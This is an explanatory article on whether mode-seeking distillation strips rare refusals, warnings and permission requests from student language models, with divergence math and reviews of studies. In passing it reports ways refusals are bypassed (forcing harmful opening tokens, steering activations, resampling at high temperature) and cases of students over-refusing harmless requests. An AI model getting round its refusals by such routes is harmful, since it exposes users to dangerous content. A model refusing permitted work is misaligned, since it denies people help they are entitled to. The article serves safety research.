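# Does Mode-Seeking Distillation Remove Rare Safety Behaviors from Language Models?

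## Distillation, refusals and the argument to be tested

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers use it to fit much of a large language model's ability into a smaller, cheaper model and, more recently, to merge several specialist models into a single general one. The student rarely copies the teacher exactly, and what it keeps depends partly on the formula used to measure how much the two differ. The most common formula now, the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, penalizes a student little for losing behaviors that the teacher shows only occasionally. Those behaviors could include refusing a dangerous request or admitting ignorance.

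### Next-token probabilities

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software running the model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product:

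P(response | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Softmax gives every token some positive probability, so no response has zero probability. Suppose a user asks for a nerve agent recipe. A model might put 97 percent of its probability on openings that lead to a refusal and 3 percent on openings that lead to compliance. For an obscure historical question, the same model might put 10 percent on saying it doesn't know and 90 percent on guessing. (These numbers are invented.) A behavior here is a share of probability, and training can greatly reduce that share without bringing it to zero.

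### Teacher, student and the text they train on

In classical distillation, the student is trained to match the teacher's whole probability distribution at each position. If the teacher gives one token 60 percent and another 30 percent, the student learns both figures, which carry more information than the most likely token alone. In a simpler form, which doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities, the teacher generates responses and the student is trained to predict them token by token.

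Training of either kind is off-policy when the text comes from the teacher or from a dataset. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a model viewed as choosing actions.) In use, a student trained off-policy has to continue its own text, and after one bad step it may be in a position that no training example covered. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces this concern to older work on imitation learning, where a small error rate ε on the states the expert visits can grow, in the worst case, into a total error of order εT² over T steps. For a reasoning model, T can be many thousands of steps in a single response.

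On-policy distillation trains the student on text it has just generated. The student responds to a prompt, and the teacher computes its own next-token probabilities at each position in the response. Training then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, and the student generates new responses for the next round. If the student makes a mistake at the fortieth token, the teacher's probabilities for later tokens are based on text that includes the mistake.

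A token-level objective matches the student's next-token distribution to the teacher's at each position separately. A sequence-level objective matches their distributions over whole responses, so the update to an early token also depends on how well student and teacher agree on all later tokens. This difference can matter a lot for safety. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, distilled an 8-billion-parameter model into a 1.7-billion-parameter one. The teacher refused 17.5 percent of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, a safety dataset. After sequence-level training, the student refused nearly all of these requests, but token-level training did not cause this problem.

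### Forward and reverse KL

A divergence is a number for how far apart two probability distributions are, and it equals zero only when they are identical. The KL divergence gives different answers depending on which distribution comes first:

- **Forward KL**, KL(teacher‖student), averages log(teacher probability ÷ student probability) over what the teacher does, and it grows without limit as the student's probability for something the teacher does goes to zero.
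- **Reverse KL**, KL(student‖teacher), averages log(student probability ÷ teacher probability) over what the student does, and it penalizes the student for doing what the teacher almost never does.

Song and Zheng illustrate the contrast with a teacher distribution that has two equal humps and a student that can form only one. Minimizing forward KL stretches the student's hump across both of the teacher's, which puts substantial probability in the gap between them, where the teacher has little. Minimizing reverse KL fits the student's hump to one of the teacher's and leaves the other uncovered. Statisticians call a peak a mode, so forward KL is described as "mode-covering" and reverse KL as "mode-seeking".

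The usual advice is therefore to use forward KL to preserve variety, and reverse KL if losing some variety is preferable to having the student produce the teacher's low-quality answers. Strauss and colleagues consider this distinction useful but coarse, because it doesn't specify which tokens a student learns, in what order or how quickly.

### How refusals get into a model

A language model does not reliably refuse requests after pretraining, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers teach it to refuse in post-training. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example conversations, some of which show a harmful request and a polite refusal. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and updates make high-scoring responses more likely. For qualities that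 a simple program cannot check, developers have traditionally trained the scoring system on human judgments.

*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of this with twelve teachers, each trained by SFT on its domain and then by large-scale RL with rewards that software can verify. One teacher specializes in safety and another in abstention, meaning withholding an answer. The others cover areas such as mathematics, coding, search and instruction following.

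A refusal is a response that declines a request, and over-refusal is declining a harmless one. Researchers commonly measure safety by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, so lower is safer. A model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero but be useless, so careful studies also measure over-refusal. ASR also does not measure what might be called cautious fallbacks: admitting ignorance, asking what the user meant, adding a warning, or stopping partway through a task. A student model could lose all of these without any change in its ASR.

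Distillation could weaken such behavior in more than one way. The teacher guides the student only on text that comes up in training. If every prompt is a mathematics problem, the teacher gives no guidance on refusing, and the student's refusals depend on its earlier ability to refuse and how much the updates disturb it. If the prompts include harmful requests, other factors also matter, including the divergence, the student's capacity and the tokens it happens to sample. A drop in refusals after training on mathematics alone is therefore poor evidence against reverse KL, because forward KL might have produced the same drop.

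### On-policy distillation in industry

Strauss and colleagues call on-policy distillation "a core component of language model post-training". The technical reports of several large open-weight models support this, though some give more detail than others.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the older use of distillation, from large models to small ones. The two flagship models went through four stages of post-training. Six smaller models, with 0.6 billion to 30 billion parameters, learned from the flagships instead, first off-policy from the teachers' written outputs and then on-policy. This took about a tenth of the GPU hours of the four-stage process. The on-policy phase minimizes the KL divergence between student and teacher, but the report does not specify its direction. The report does not list safety among the five target capabilities of the flagships' final RL stage,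 though one of the five, preference alignment, might include some safety training. Its post-training evaluations cover general knowledge, instruction following, writing, mathematics, coding and languages, but not refusals. In those evaluations, the Qwen team sampled only from the 20 most probable tokens at each step, so an answer whose opening token ranked lower could not have appeared in the results, even if the student had learned it.

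By 2026 developers were using the method to merge specialist models into one. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes three training stages: general SFT, separate training of a teacher for each domain, and on-policy distillation of all the teachers into one student. The student also receives a reward for verifiably correct outcomes, so any change in its behavior could come from the distillation or the reward.

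*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further. DeepSeek kept most of the pipeline of its previous model but replaced the RL stage that had mixed different domains together entirely with on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers. Its report is explicit about the loss, a weighted sum of reverse KL terms:

L = Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(student‖expertᵢ)

DeepSeek computes each term over the full vocabulary. Earlier projects often saved memory by scoring only the token that the student sampled, but DeepSeek found this noisy and prone to making training unstable. The account of the distillation stage gives a mathematics expert and a coding expert as examples of teachers, but mentions no safety expert.

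Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduces a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and highlights reinforcement learning in general, agentic and coding domains at several levels of reasoning effort. The commentary *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* counts nine teachers, one for each combination of three domains and three effort levels. The study notes *Kimi K3*, by Diogenes / Oratis, identify the step that merged them as multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Neither account specifies which divergence was used. A division into those three domains leaves no teacher devoted to safety, although the general teachers may well have been trained on safety data.

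Developers who name a divergence usually name reverse KL, which is mode-seeking. Solar Open 2 applies it at every position of the student's responses, and *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls it the "de facto loss" for on-policy distillation. That paper also questions whether the exact formula matters much. In its experiments, replacing the KL signal with +1 for tokens that the teacher rates as more probable than the student does, and −1 for tokens it rates as less probable, gave comparable or better results.

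On-policy training can use forward KL instead of the usual reverse KL. *Micius-Flash* (2026) merges four specialist teachers with forward KL, computed on the teacher's 32 most probable tokens plus one category for the rest. In the training library verl, the choice is a configuration setting. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists a forward KL option in verl that uses the teacher's top tokens and several reverse KL estimators that use only the sampled token.

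The sampled-token shortcut also remains in use at scale. *Motif 3* (2026) uses one number per position, the log probability that the teacher gives to the token the student wrote, although its software could compare full distributions. A token the student rarely writes therefore rarely gets a score. Seven specialists supervise the student, each on its own domain, and this stage uses no other rewards.

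Of these models, only Solar Open 2 clearly has teachers for both safety and abstention. This is weak evidence about the others, because companies often leave safety data out of technical reports and a student may already refuse before distillation begins. So an outsider usually cannot tell from the published recipe whether any part of the distillation stage was meant to preserve refusals.

### The argument

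When users ask about combining two common medicines, a teacher model might answer directly 95 percent of the time and ask about dosage first the other 5 percent. If a developer distills it into a smaller student with reverse KL, the student might stop asking about dosage. The developer could still release the student because its training loss looks normal and its benchmark scores don't drop. The general argument behind this worry has four premises.

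1. **Reverse KL charges little for dropping a low-probability behavior.** A student that never does what its teacher does 5 percent of the time pays a small, bounded penalty, where forward KL would impose one without a ceiling.
2. **Real students differ enough from their teachers for this to matter.** Both divergences reach zero only at an exact match, so a student that could copy its teacher perfectly, and had enough training to do so, would have no reason to drop anything under either. The argument needs a capacity gap, meaning a difference between what the teacher does and what the student is able to represent, or else training that stops well short of a match.
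3. **Safety behaviors are low-probability in the sense that counts.** A refusal may be rare because few users make harmful requests, or because the teacher gives it only now and then to the same request, and the premise has to hold for the kind of rarity that reverse KL actually acts on.
4. **The loss escapes ordinary checks.** Neither the training loss nor the benchmarks that developers routinely run would reveal that the behavior had gone.

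The conclusion is that mode-seeking distillation removes safety behavior without developers noticing. Premises 1 to 3 support the claim that the behavior is removed, and premise 4 supports the claim that developers don't notice. If only premise 4 were false, students would still lose refusals and warnings, but developers could see the loss and restore these behaviors with further training.

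## Three ways a safety behavior can be rare

The third premise of the argument is that safety behaviors are low-probability in the sense that reverse KL acts on. "Rare" could mean three different things here:

- **The prompt is rare.** One request in a thousand is harmful, and the teacher refuses 99 percent of those.
- **The refusal is a minority answer.** The teacher refuses a particular borderline request 5 percent of the time and answers it the other 95 percent.
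- **The behavior is rare in the student.** Before distillation, the student almost never refuses a certain request, whatever the teacher does.

Only the minority answer fits the usual account of mode-seeking.

### The overall refusal rate

A model's overall refusal rate is a weighted average over prompts:

overall refusal rate = Σₓ (frequency of prompt x) × (probability of refusing x)

The probability of refusing a prompt is the sum of the probabilities of many possible refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) estimates it by adding up the probabilities that a model gives to a fixed list of refusals, such as "I cannot" and "It is not ethical".

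Very different teachers can have the same overall rate. Suppose that neither teacher below refuses anything else:

| | Share of all requests | Probability of refusing them | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A, harmful requests | 0.1% | 99% | 0.099% |
| Teacher B, borderline requests | 1.98% | 5% | 0.099% |

Both teachers refuse 99 of every 100,000 requests. If their students stopped refusing, teacher A's student would comply with all harmful requests, up from 1% for its teacher, and teacher B's student would answer all borderline requests, up from 95%.

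The same averaging affects real measurements. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to a series of chatbots and counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2022, included this disclaimer in 26.3 percent of its answers overall, but the rate was 80.7 percent for questions about mental health and 0.3 percent for questions about medication. The disclaimer was therefore usual for mental health questions, even though most answers overall lacked it. The 80.7 percent could itself be an average over questions that always drew a disclaimer and questions that never did, and three runs per question are too few to tell.

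The rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers biological research prompts, models refused directly in 29.1 percent of trials, complied partially in 15.8 percent, and complied fully in 52.8 percent. A two-way count has to classify partial compliance as either refusal or compliance. Some refusals also come from outside the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals that the model writes from blocks by a classifier that screens requests and by a filter that checks finished responses. Only the written refusals are in the token probabilities that a student learns to match.

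### What the training loss measures

A distillation loss has the same form as the overall refusal rate, with a divergence in place of the refusal probability:

loss = Σₓ (share of prompt x in the training set) × (divergence between student and teacher on x)

The loss in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is an average of this kind over prompts, responses and tokens. A prompt's frequency sets its weight in the average but does not change the divergence computed on that prompt. If the teacher refuses a harmful prompt 99 percent of the time, refusal is its main mode on that prompt, and a mode-seeking student should move toward it.

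The direction of KL matters little for a rare prompt. Suppose the only outcomes are refusing and complying, and the student refuses 1 percent of the time where the teacher refuses 99 percent. Forward and reverse KL then both equal 0.98 × ln 99, or about 4.5. Switching direction would not increase this failure's contribution to the training loss, but adding more harmful prompts to the training set would.

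Developers choose the training prompts, which need not resemble real use. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss with one term for harmful prompts and another for harmless ones, so harmful requests count for far more than they would in ordinary traffic. Without harmful prompts, the first term disappears, and training affects how the model handles harmful requests only indirectly, by changing weights that all prompts share.

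Those side effects could be broad. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) traces refusal to one direction in a model's internal activations, so an update that weakened that direction might affect refusals of many unrelated requests. Side effects can also make a model either safer or less safe. In one comparison by Qin and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on safety data in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali lowered the attack success rate in Italian from 14.0 to 6.0 percent but raised it in Javanese from 19.7 to 35.9 percent. Neither Italian nor Javanese was in the training data.

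A safety behavior can be rare in the student. Strauss and colleagues show that reverse KL pushes on a token in proportion to the probability the student already gives it, so a student that rarely refuses may be slow to learn to refuse, even from a teacher that almost always does.

### Why the first tokens largely decide a refusal

So far we have treated refusal as a single outcome, but a student learns it token by token, and some tokens matter more than others. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of cases, and Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" in 96.7 percent.

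They then tested whether the opening determines the rest of the response. They forced the base versions of these models, which had no safety training, to start each response with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful responses fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent for Llama and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent for Gemma. The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that someone who starts to decline usually goes on declining. They also forced the safety-trained Llama model to begin with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and it produced harmful content 42.1 percent of the time.

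Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training would produce this pattern. In two Llama base models, the probability of each next token in a refusal rises sharply after the first few positions and then levels off. Where the base model can already continue a refusal by itself, training has little to correct, so the updates concentrate on the tokens that start the refusal. Their proof assumes the model is nearly certain of the later tokens, but the measured probabilities are closer to one half, so the proof describes an idealized version of the effect.

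Fu and colleagues found a similar concentration in a distillation setting. Their teacher was a copy of the student with extra safety instructions in its prompt. On 500 harmful requests, the divergence between teacher and student peaked within the first 10 tokens of the response and decayed after the 30th. It was especially large at words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly".

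A refusal that a model gives only occasionally should therefore appear mainly as a low-probability opening token. The best direct evidence comes from *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024), in which Hu, Piet and colleagues sampled 100 responses from Llama 2 to each of 200 prompts, half of them toxic. Classifying the prompts by their share of refusals was 80.5 percent accurate. Classifying them by only the model's score for "Sorry" as the first token, without generating any text, was 81.0 percent accurate. However, the score for "Sorry" correlated only weakly with the refusal rate on individual prompts, and a model can open a refusal in other ways. For Llama-3.1-8B, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that "I" opens the large majority of refusals and almost no compliant answers, which often start with "The" or "To".

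If a teacher refuses a borderline request 5 percent of the time, it probably gives openings such as "I" and "Sorry" a combined probability of about 5 percent. Much of the rest of the refusal follows from the opening, so a student that lost that probability at this one position would lose the whole refusal.

The opening is less decisive in some models. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training method scored 9.0 on a measure of how strongly models suppress unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100, compared with 3.3 for standard preference training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harmfulness in a model's internal states become clearer deeper into a response, though the model may not act on them.

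Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, are a bigger exception. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled how two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 responded to harmful requests. The vast majority of responses began with words like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused, so a low probability of starting with "Sorry" would be a poor indicator of how often these models refuse. Forcing a single safety-related token at the start still cut the attack success rate from 37.4 to 4.5 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2 to 20.1 percent in the 7-billion-parameter one.

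The reasoning can also sustain a refusal. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, manipulated the internal activations of one of these distilled models to make it comply. This reversed 39 percent of refusals when they kept the chain of thought fixed and 70 percent when they removed it. In poorly aligned reasoning models, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that the internal refusal signal drops sharply over the last few tokens of reasoning, just before the answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding whether to comply, and the effect of this safety training peaks around the decision token. A developer looking for a minority refusal in a model that reasons before answering should examine the point where the model decides, which may be hundreds of tokens into the response.

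### Warnings, admissions of ignorance and requests for permission

A warning in the middle of a helpful answer is hard to classify because it has no fixed position. Suppose that an answer has 20 sentences and that, after each one, the teacher has a 5 percent chance of adding a warning if it hasn't already done so. The chance that the answer contains a warning is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Most answers therefore include a warning, even though the teacher is unlikely to begin one at any given position. A student trained with a token-level objective could lose this behavior.

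It is unclear whether real warnings work this way, because the medical studies count whole responses. Their counts also vary with the definition. Sharma and colleagues found that explicit disclaimers had fallen to 0.97 percent of answers by 2025, but they did not count advice to see a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* did count referrals and found a disclaimer or referral in 99 percent of responses. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports disclaimers in 82.8 percent of answers to text questions about low back pain and 28 percent of answers to questions with images. Sharma and colleagues could not determine what caused the decline they measured, so it is not evidence about distillation.

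"I don't know" often comes at the start of a response, where it resembles a refusal. But a model can also write half a sentence about a treaty before it has to give a date it doesn't know. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) cites earlier research which found that information about truthfulness is concentrated in the tokens that state the exact answer. At those positions, the alternatives to admitting ignorance may be dozens of plausible dates, each with a small probability. Copying the teacher is also sometimes the wrong goal. A larger teacher knows more, so a student that matched the teacher's rate of admitting ignorance on every question would guess too often.

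For an agent, which carries out a task over many steps, the "prompt" at each step includes everything that has happened so far. An agent might ask permission every time it is about to delete files but seldom ask overall, because it seldom deletes files. In that case the prompt is rare, and it occurs in on-policy training only if the student's own actions lead to it. Alternatively, the agent might ask occasionally in many kinds of situations, which would make asking a minority answer.

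Published averages do not distinguish these possibilities. The closest available figure measures how often a model asks for clarification, not permission. According to Anthropic data relayed by the software company Cosmic, Anthropic's model Claude asked for clarification in 16.4 percent of turns on the most complex goals. If every turn carried that same chance independently, Claude would ask at least once in about 83 percent of ten-turn tasks. It is more likely that only a minority of turns call for a question, which could produce the same average.

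### Whether a minority refusal is worth keeping

There is a good case for letting distillation remove some minority refusals. If a teacher refuses a request 5 percent of the time, a user who is refused can ask again and will almost certainly get an answer, so the refusal offers little protection. The refusal may also be a mistake, the kind of low-quality output that developers choose reverse KL to suppress. The teacher that Strauss and colleagues used refused some harmless requests, and those refusals are obvious candidates for removal, at least where the teacher refused a given request only occasionally.

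The minority answer can also be the unsafe one, in which case a student that dropped it would be safer than its teacher. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took prompts that seven models refused when always choosing the most probable token. They then sampled ten responses to each prompt at a high temperature, which flattens the token probabilities. For 14.5 to 38.2 percent of the prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten responses was a coherent non-refusal.

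Repeated sampling suggests that many minority refusals fall in gray areas. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each, at several temperatures, on four models. Between 18 and 28 percent of the prompts, depending on the model, produced a mix of refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. The paper counts a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 runs agreed. In Llama 3.1 8B, 89.3 percent of the copyright-related prompts were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm prompts. Some prompts on other topics were also unstable, including a request for harmful instructions that drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers. Some of the variation was measurement error, because the AI judges that labeled the responses were not fully consistent.

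Even when a model answers a prompt, the low probability it assigned to refusing can also help identify toxic prompts. Hu and colleagues found that this probability tends to be higher for toxic prompts than for benign ones. Their full detector, which uses the scores of many possible first tokens, caught 42.5 percent of the toxic prompts in one dataset while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of the benign ones. LlamaGuard, a separate safety classifier, caught 5.3 percent at the same false-alarm rate. A student that reduced the probability of every refusal opening by the same factor might preserve the difference between toxic and benign prompts, but one that pushed all these probabilities to nearly zero could remove it.

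The case for dropping minority behavior is much weaker when the behavior is a warning or a question. A warning that reaches one user in twenty can still help that user, even if they ask again and get an answer without it. An agent that asked permission at every turn would be useless, so a low rate of asking may be what its developers intended.

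## What each divergence charges for dropping a behavior

Suppose a teacher refuses a borderline request 1 percent of the time and its student learns never to refuse it. According to the first premise, reverse KL gives a small, bounded penalty for dropping the refusal, while forward KL gives an unlimited one. This claim is about formulas, so we can settle it with algebra, which also gives the penalty under several compromises between the two divergences and shows where reverse KL is stricter.

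### f-divergences and alpha-divergences

Call the teacher's distribution P and the student's distribution Q. Both KL divergences belong to a class called f-divergences, which compare the distributions through the ratio P/Q. In the form that Song and Zheng give,

D_f(P‖Q) = Σ Q · f(P/Q)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes, which can be single tokens or whole responses, and f is a convex function (one that curves upward) with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u ln u gives forward KL, and f(u) = −ln u gives reverse KL. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, explain the difference by comparing how these two functions behave. As the ratio u grows, which corresponds to an omission by the student, u ln u goes to infinity, whereas −ln u goes to infinity as u shrinks to zero, which corresponds to an addition.

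Alpha-divergences are f-divergences with an adjustable setting, α:

D_α(P‖Q) = [1 − Σ P^α Q^(1−α)] / [α(1−α)]

At α = 0 and α = 1 the formula is zero divided by zero, but it has a limit at each end. When α is near 0, each term P^α Q^(1−α) equals Q · exp(α ln(P/Q)), or approximately Q + αQ ln(P/Q). The student's probabilities add up to one, so the numerator is approximately −α Σ Q ln(P/Q), which is α times reverse KL. Dividing by α(1−α) and letting α go to 0 leaves reverse KL. The same steps near α = 1, with P and Q exchanged, leave forward KL. As Minka (2005) notes in *Divergence measures and message passing*, changing α to 1 − α swaps the two distributions. The formula is therefore symmetric in teacher and student at α = 0.5, a case known as the Hellinger distance.

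The Jensen–Shannon divergence is another compromise. It compares each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

M is the average of P and Q, so neither P/M nor Q/M can exceed 2, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) uses a generalized version that replaces the equal weights with β and 1 − β. Its gradients behave like those of forward KL when β is near 0 and like those of reverse KL when β is near 1.

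### The cost of dropping an answer

Let p be the probability that the teacher gives to some behavior. The student drops the behavior completely and rescales everything else, so that each remaining response rises from P to P/(1−p). Dropped responses add nothing to the sum in the alpha-divergence, because Q is zero for them. Each remaining response adds

P^α · [P/(1−p)]^(1−α) = P · (1−p)^(α−1)

The remaining values of P add up to 1 − p, so the whole sum is (1−p)^α, and

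cost of dropping = [1 − (1−p)^α] / [α(1−α)]

For small p, this penalty is about p/(1−α). As α approaches 0, the exact expression approaches −ln(1−p), the penalty under reverse KL. As α approaches 1, it grows without limit. Minka gives p/(1−α) as the exact penalty when probabilities need not add up to one, since the remaining responses then don't have to be rescaled. When they do, the penalty is smallest if the student raises the probability of every remaining response by the same factor, and larger if it also distorts their relative probabilities.

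The table below shows each divergence's penalty for dropping a behavior with a probability of 1 percent. The last column covers a student that still shows the behavior once in a million responses.

| Divergence | Cost if the student never shows it | Cost if the student shows it with probability 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (α → 0) | 0.0101 | 0.0100 |
| Alpha-divergence, α = 0.5 | 0.0201 | 0.0197 |
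| Alpha-divergence, α = 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.056 |
| Forward KL (α → 1) | infinite | 0.082 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.0035 | 0.0035 |

The premise is correct, but the infinite penalty never applies in practice because softmax never produces an exact zero. Forward KL also rises slowly as the student's probability falls. Each tenfold drop adds p × ln 10, or 0.023 in this example. For a student that has lost the behavior for all practical purposes, the forward KL penalty is about eight times the reverse KL penalty.

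If the teacher is split 50–50 between two answers to a question, a student that splits 57–43 receives a penalty of about 0.01 under either KL. Reverse KL gives about the same penalty to a student that loses a 1 percent refusal entirely. Forward KL penalizes the student with one refusal in a million about as much as it would penalize a student for splitting roughly 70–30 on the 50–50 question.

The Jensen–Shannon figure is the lowest in the table partly because of its scale. When student and teacher are close, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only about a quarter of either KL, and a developer can offset that constant factor by raising the learning rate. Multiplied by four, the Jensen–Shannon penalty for dropping the behavior is 0.0139, between the penalties for reverse KL and α = 0.5. The divergence is still bounded, so it has the same weakness as reverse KL in a slightly milder form.

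The penalty for dropping a behavior grows with how often the teacher shows it. If the teacher asks about dosage 5 percent of the time and the student never asks, the penalty under reverse KL is 0.051. Under forward KL it is about 0.49 if the student still asks once in a million times. The penalty accumulates when the teacher has a 5 percent chance of giving a warning after each sentence of a 20-sentence answer. A student that never warns incurs 0.051 at each of the 20 positions, or 1.03 in all. Treating the answer as a whole gives the same total, because the teacher includes a warning 64 percent of the time and −ln(1 − 0.64) is also about 1.03. A behavior that is rare at every position can therefore carry a large penalty even under reverse KL. However, Agarwal and colleagues divide the total by the number of tokens in the response, so in a long answer dropping either behavior adds very little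 to the average.

These penalties depend on how a paper defines α, and definitions vary. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) reverses the scale used here, with forward KL at 0 and reverse KL at 1. Its α = 0.9 is 0.1 here, where dropping a 1 percent behavior gives a divergence of 0.011, compared with 0.100 at 0.9. *O²PD* (2026) runs from −1 for reverse KL to 1 for forward KL, so its midpoint is 0 instead of 0.5. *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the formula above but calls the setting λ. It also covers a two-parameter version, the α-β-divergence, which reduces to the formula above when the parameters add up to one. *ABKD* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) bases a distillation method on a divergence also called the α-β-divergence. In *AMiD* (2025), α refers to how the method mixes the teacher's and student's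 distributions, not to the divergence.

A paper can misstate the direction of the KL it uses. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) reports that one paper on self-distillation describes its loss as reverse KL while its code uses forward KL.

### When refusing is the teacher's usual answer

A student can depart from its teacher by dropping behaviors or by adding ones that the teacher doesn't have. Researchers measure these two errors separately with recall and precision, terms borrowed from search engines. In the simplest definition discussed in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025), recall is the share of the teacher's probability that falls on responses the student can produce, and precision is the share of the student's probability that falls on responses the teacher can produce. A student that drops a refusal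 that the teacher gives 1 percent of the time, and changes nothing else, has a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 1. But softmax gives every response some probability, so under this definition both measures are always exactly 1 for models that use it. The paper therefore mainly uses a version that compares how much probability each model gives to a response.

Most refusals of plainly dangerous requests raise a problem of precision. Take a teacher that complies with a harmful request with probability 0.0001 and a student that complies with probability 0.1. The two divergences are

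reverse KL = 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.0001) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.9999) ≈ 0.60

forward KL = 0.0001 × ln(0.0001/0.1) + 0.9999 × ln(0.9999/0.9) ≈ 0.10

Reverse KL penalizes the unsafe 10 percent nearly six times as heavily as forward KL does. If the teacher complied only once in a million times, reverse KL would rise to 1.06, while forward KL would barely change. With only two outcomes, reverse KL stays larger than forward KL until the student complies as often as the teacher refuses.

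This is the omission result with teacher and student exchanged. Kruszewski and colleagues consider an extreme case in which a checker sets the probability of every incorrect answer in the target distribution to exactly zero. For each unit of probability that the student puts on such answers, they list a penalty of 1 under forward KL, 2 at α = 0.5 and no limit under reverse KL. For a small behavior that the student omits, the corresponding penalties are 1 under reverse KL, 2 at α = 0.5 and no limit under forward KL. No setting of α between 0 and 1 gives a small penalty for both errors or an unlimited penalty for both. A developer who mainly wants to preserve the teacher's firm refusals therefore has a reason to choose reverse KL.

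### One Gaussian fitted to two peaks

Minka's paper, which covers the whole alpha family of divergences, has an earlier version of the two-humped picture that Song and Zheng use to illustrate mode-seeking. Minka mixes two bell curves (Gaussians), one tall and narrow and the other short and wide, and looks for the single bell curve that minimizes each alpha-divergence to the mixture. The best fit covers one peak when α is a large negative number and stretches over the whole mixture when α is a large positive number. In between, the fit changes smoothly, and it changes fastest around α = 0.5.

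The peak that survives is the one with the most total probability, which need not be the highest, because the penalty for leaving out a part is smallest for the part with the least probability. Minka gives a more extreme example, in which 100 identical bell curves in a row form a plateau. The best single curve under the mode-seeking divergences is only as wide as one of the 100.

Minka's paper compares algorithms that approximate a complicated probability model with a simpler one. It isn't about neural networks, but one of its examples applies to text better than the bell curves do. In this example, a variable x equals 0 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise, and a second variable y always equals x. The approximation has to treat the two as independent. Under forward KL, the approximation keeps both cases but puts 3/8 of its probability on combinations in which x and y differ, which never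 occur. For every α up to 0.5, which includes reverse KL, the approximation gives zero probability to the case in which both are 0.

For refusals, x could be the first half of an answer and y the second half, with 0 meaning refusal. If a student had to choose the halves independently, under forward KL it would sometimes begin with an apology and continue with the recipe, while under reverse KL it would never refuse. Minka concludes that "None of the approximations is inherently superior", since the choice depends on which properties of the original are important.

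Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) applied this reasoning to language models in *MiniLLM*, citing Minka. Distillation at the time usually minimized forward KL, which they considered suitable for classification, where there are few possible answers. Open-ended text has far more modes than a small student can express, and they argued that forward KL then pushes the student to assign probability to text that the teacher would hardly ever generate. With reverse KL, the student "avoids learning too many long-tail variants" and can prioritize correctness. They illustrated the point with a single Gaussian fitted to a mixture.

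An occasional safety warning is also a long-tail variant, so mode-seeking distillation might remove it. Gu and colleagues tested their method on five sets of instructions, with students of 120 million to 7 billion parameters in the main experiments, and judged the loss of diversity to be negligible. Their measures were GPT-4's ratings, human preferences and overlap with reference answers, so they could easily have missed a small change in how often a student warned or refused.

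MiniLLM's objective also explains why reverse KL and on-policy training often appear together. Reverse KL over whole responses is an average over what the student writes, so estimating it directly requires text from the student. Zucchet and Linderman argue that developers often use the divergence that comes with this derivation without choosing it separately.

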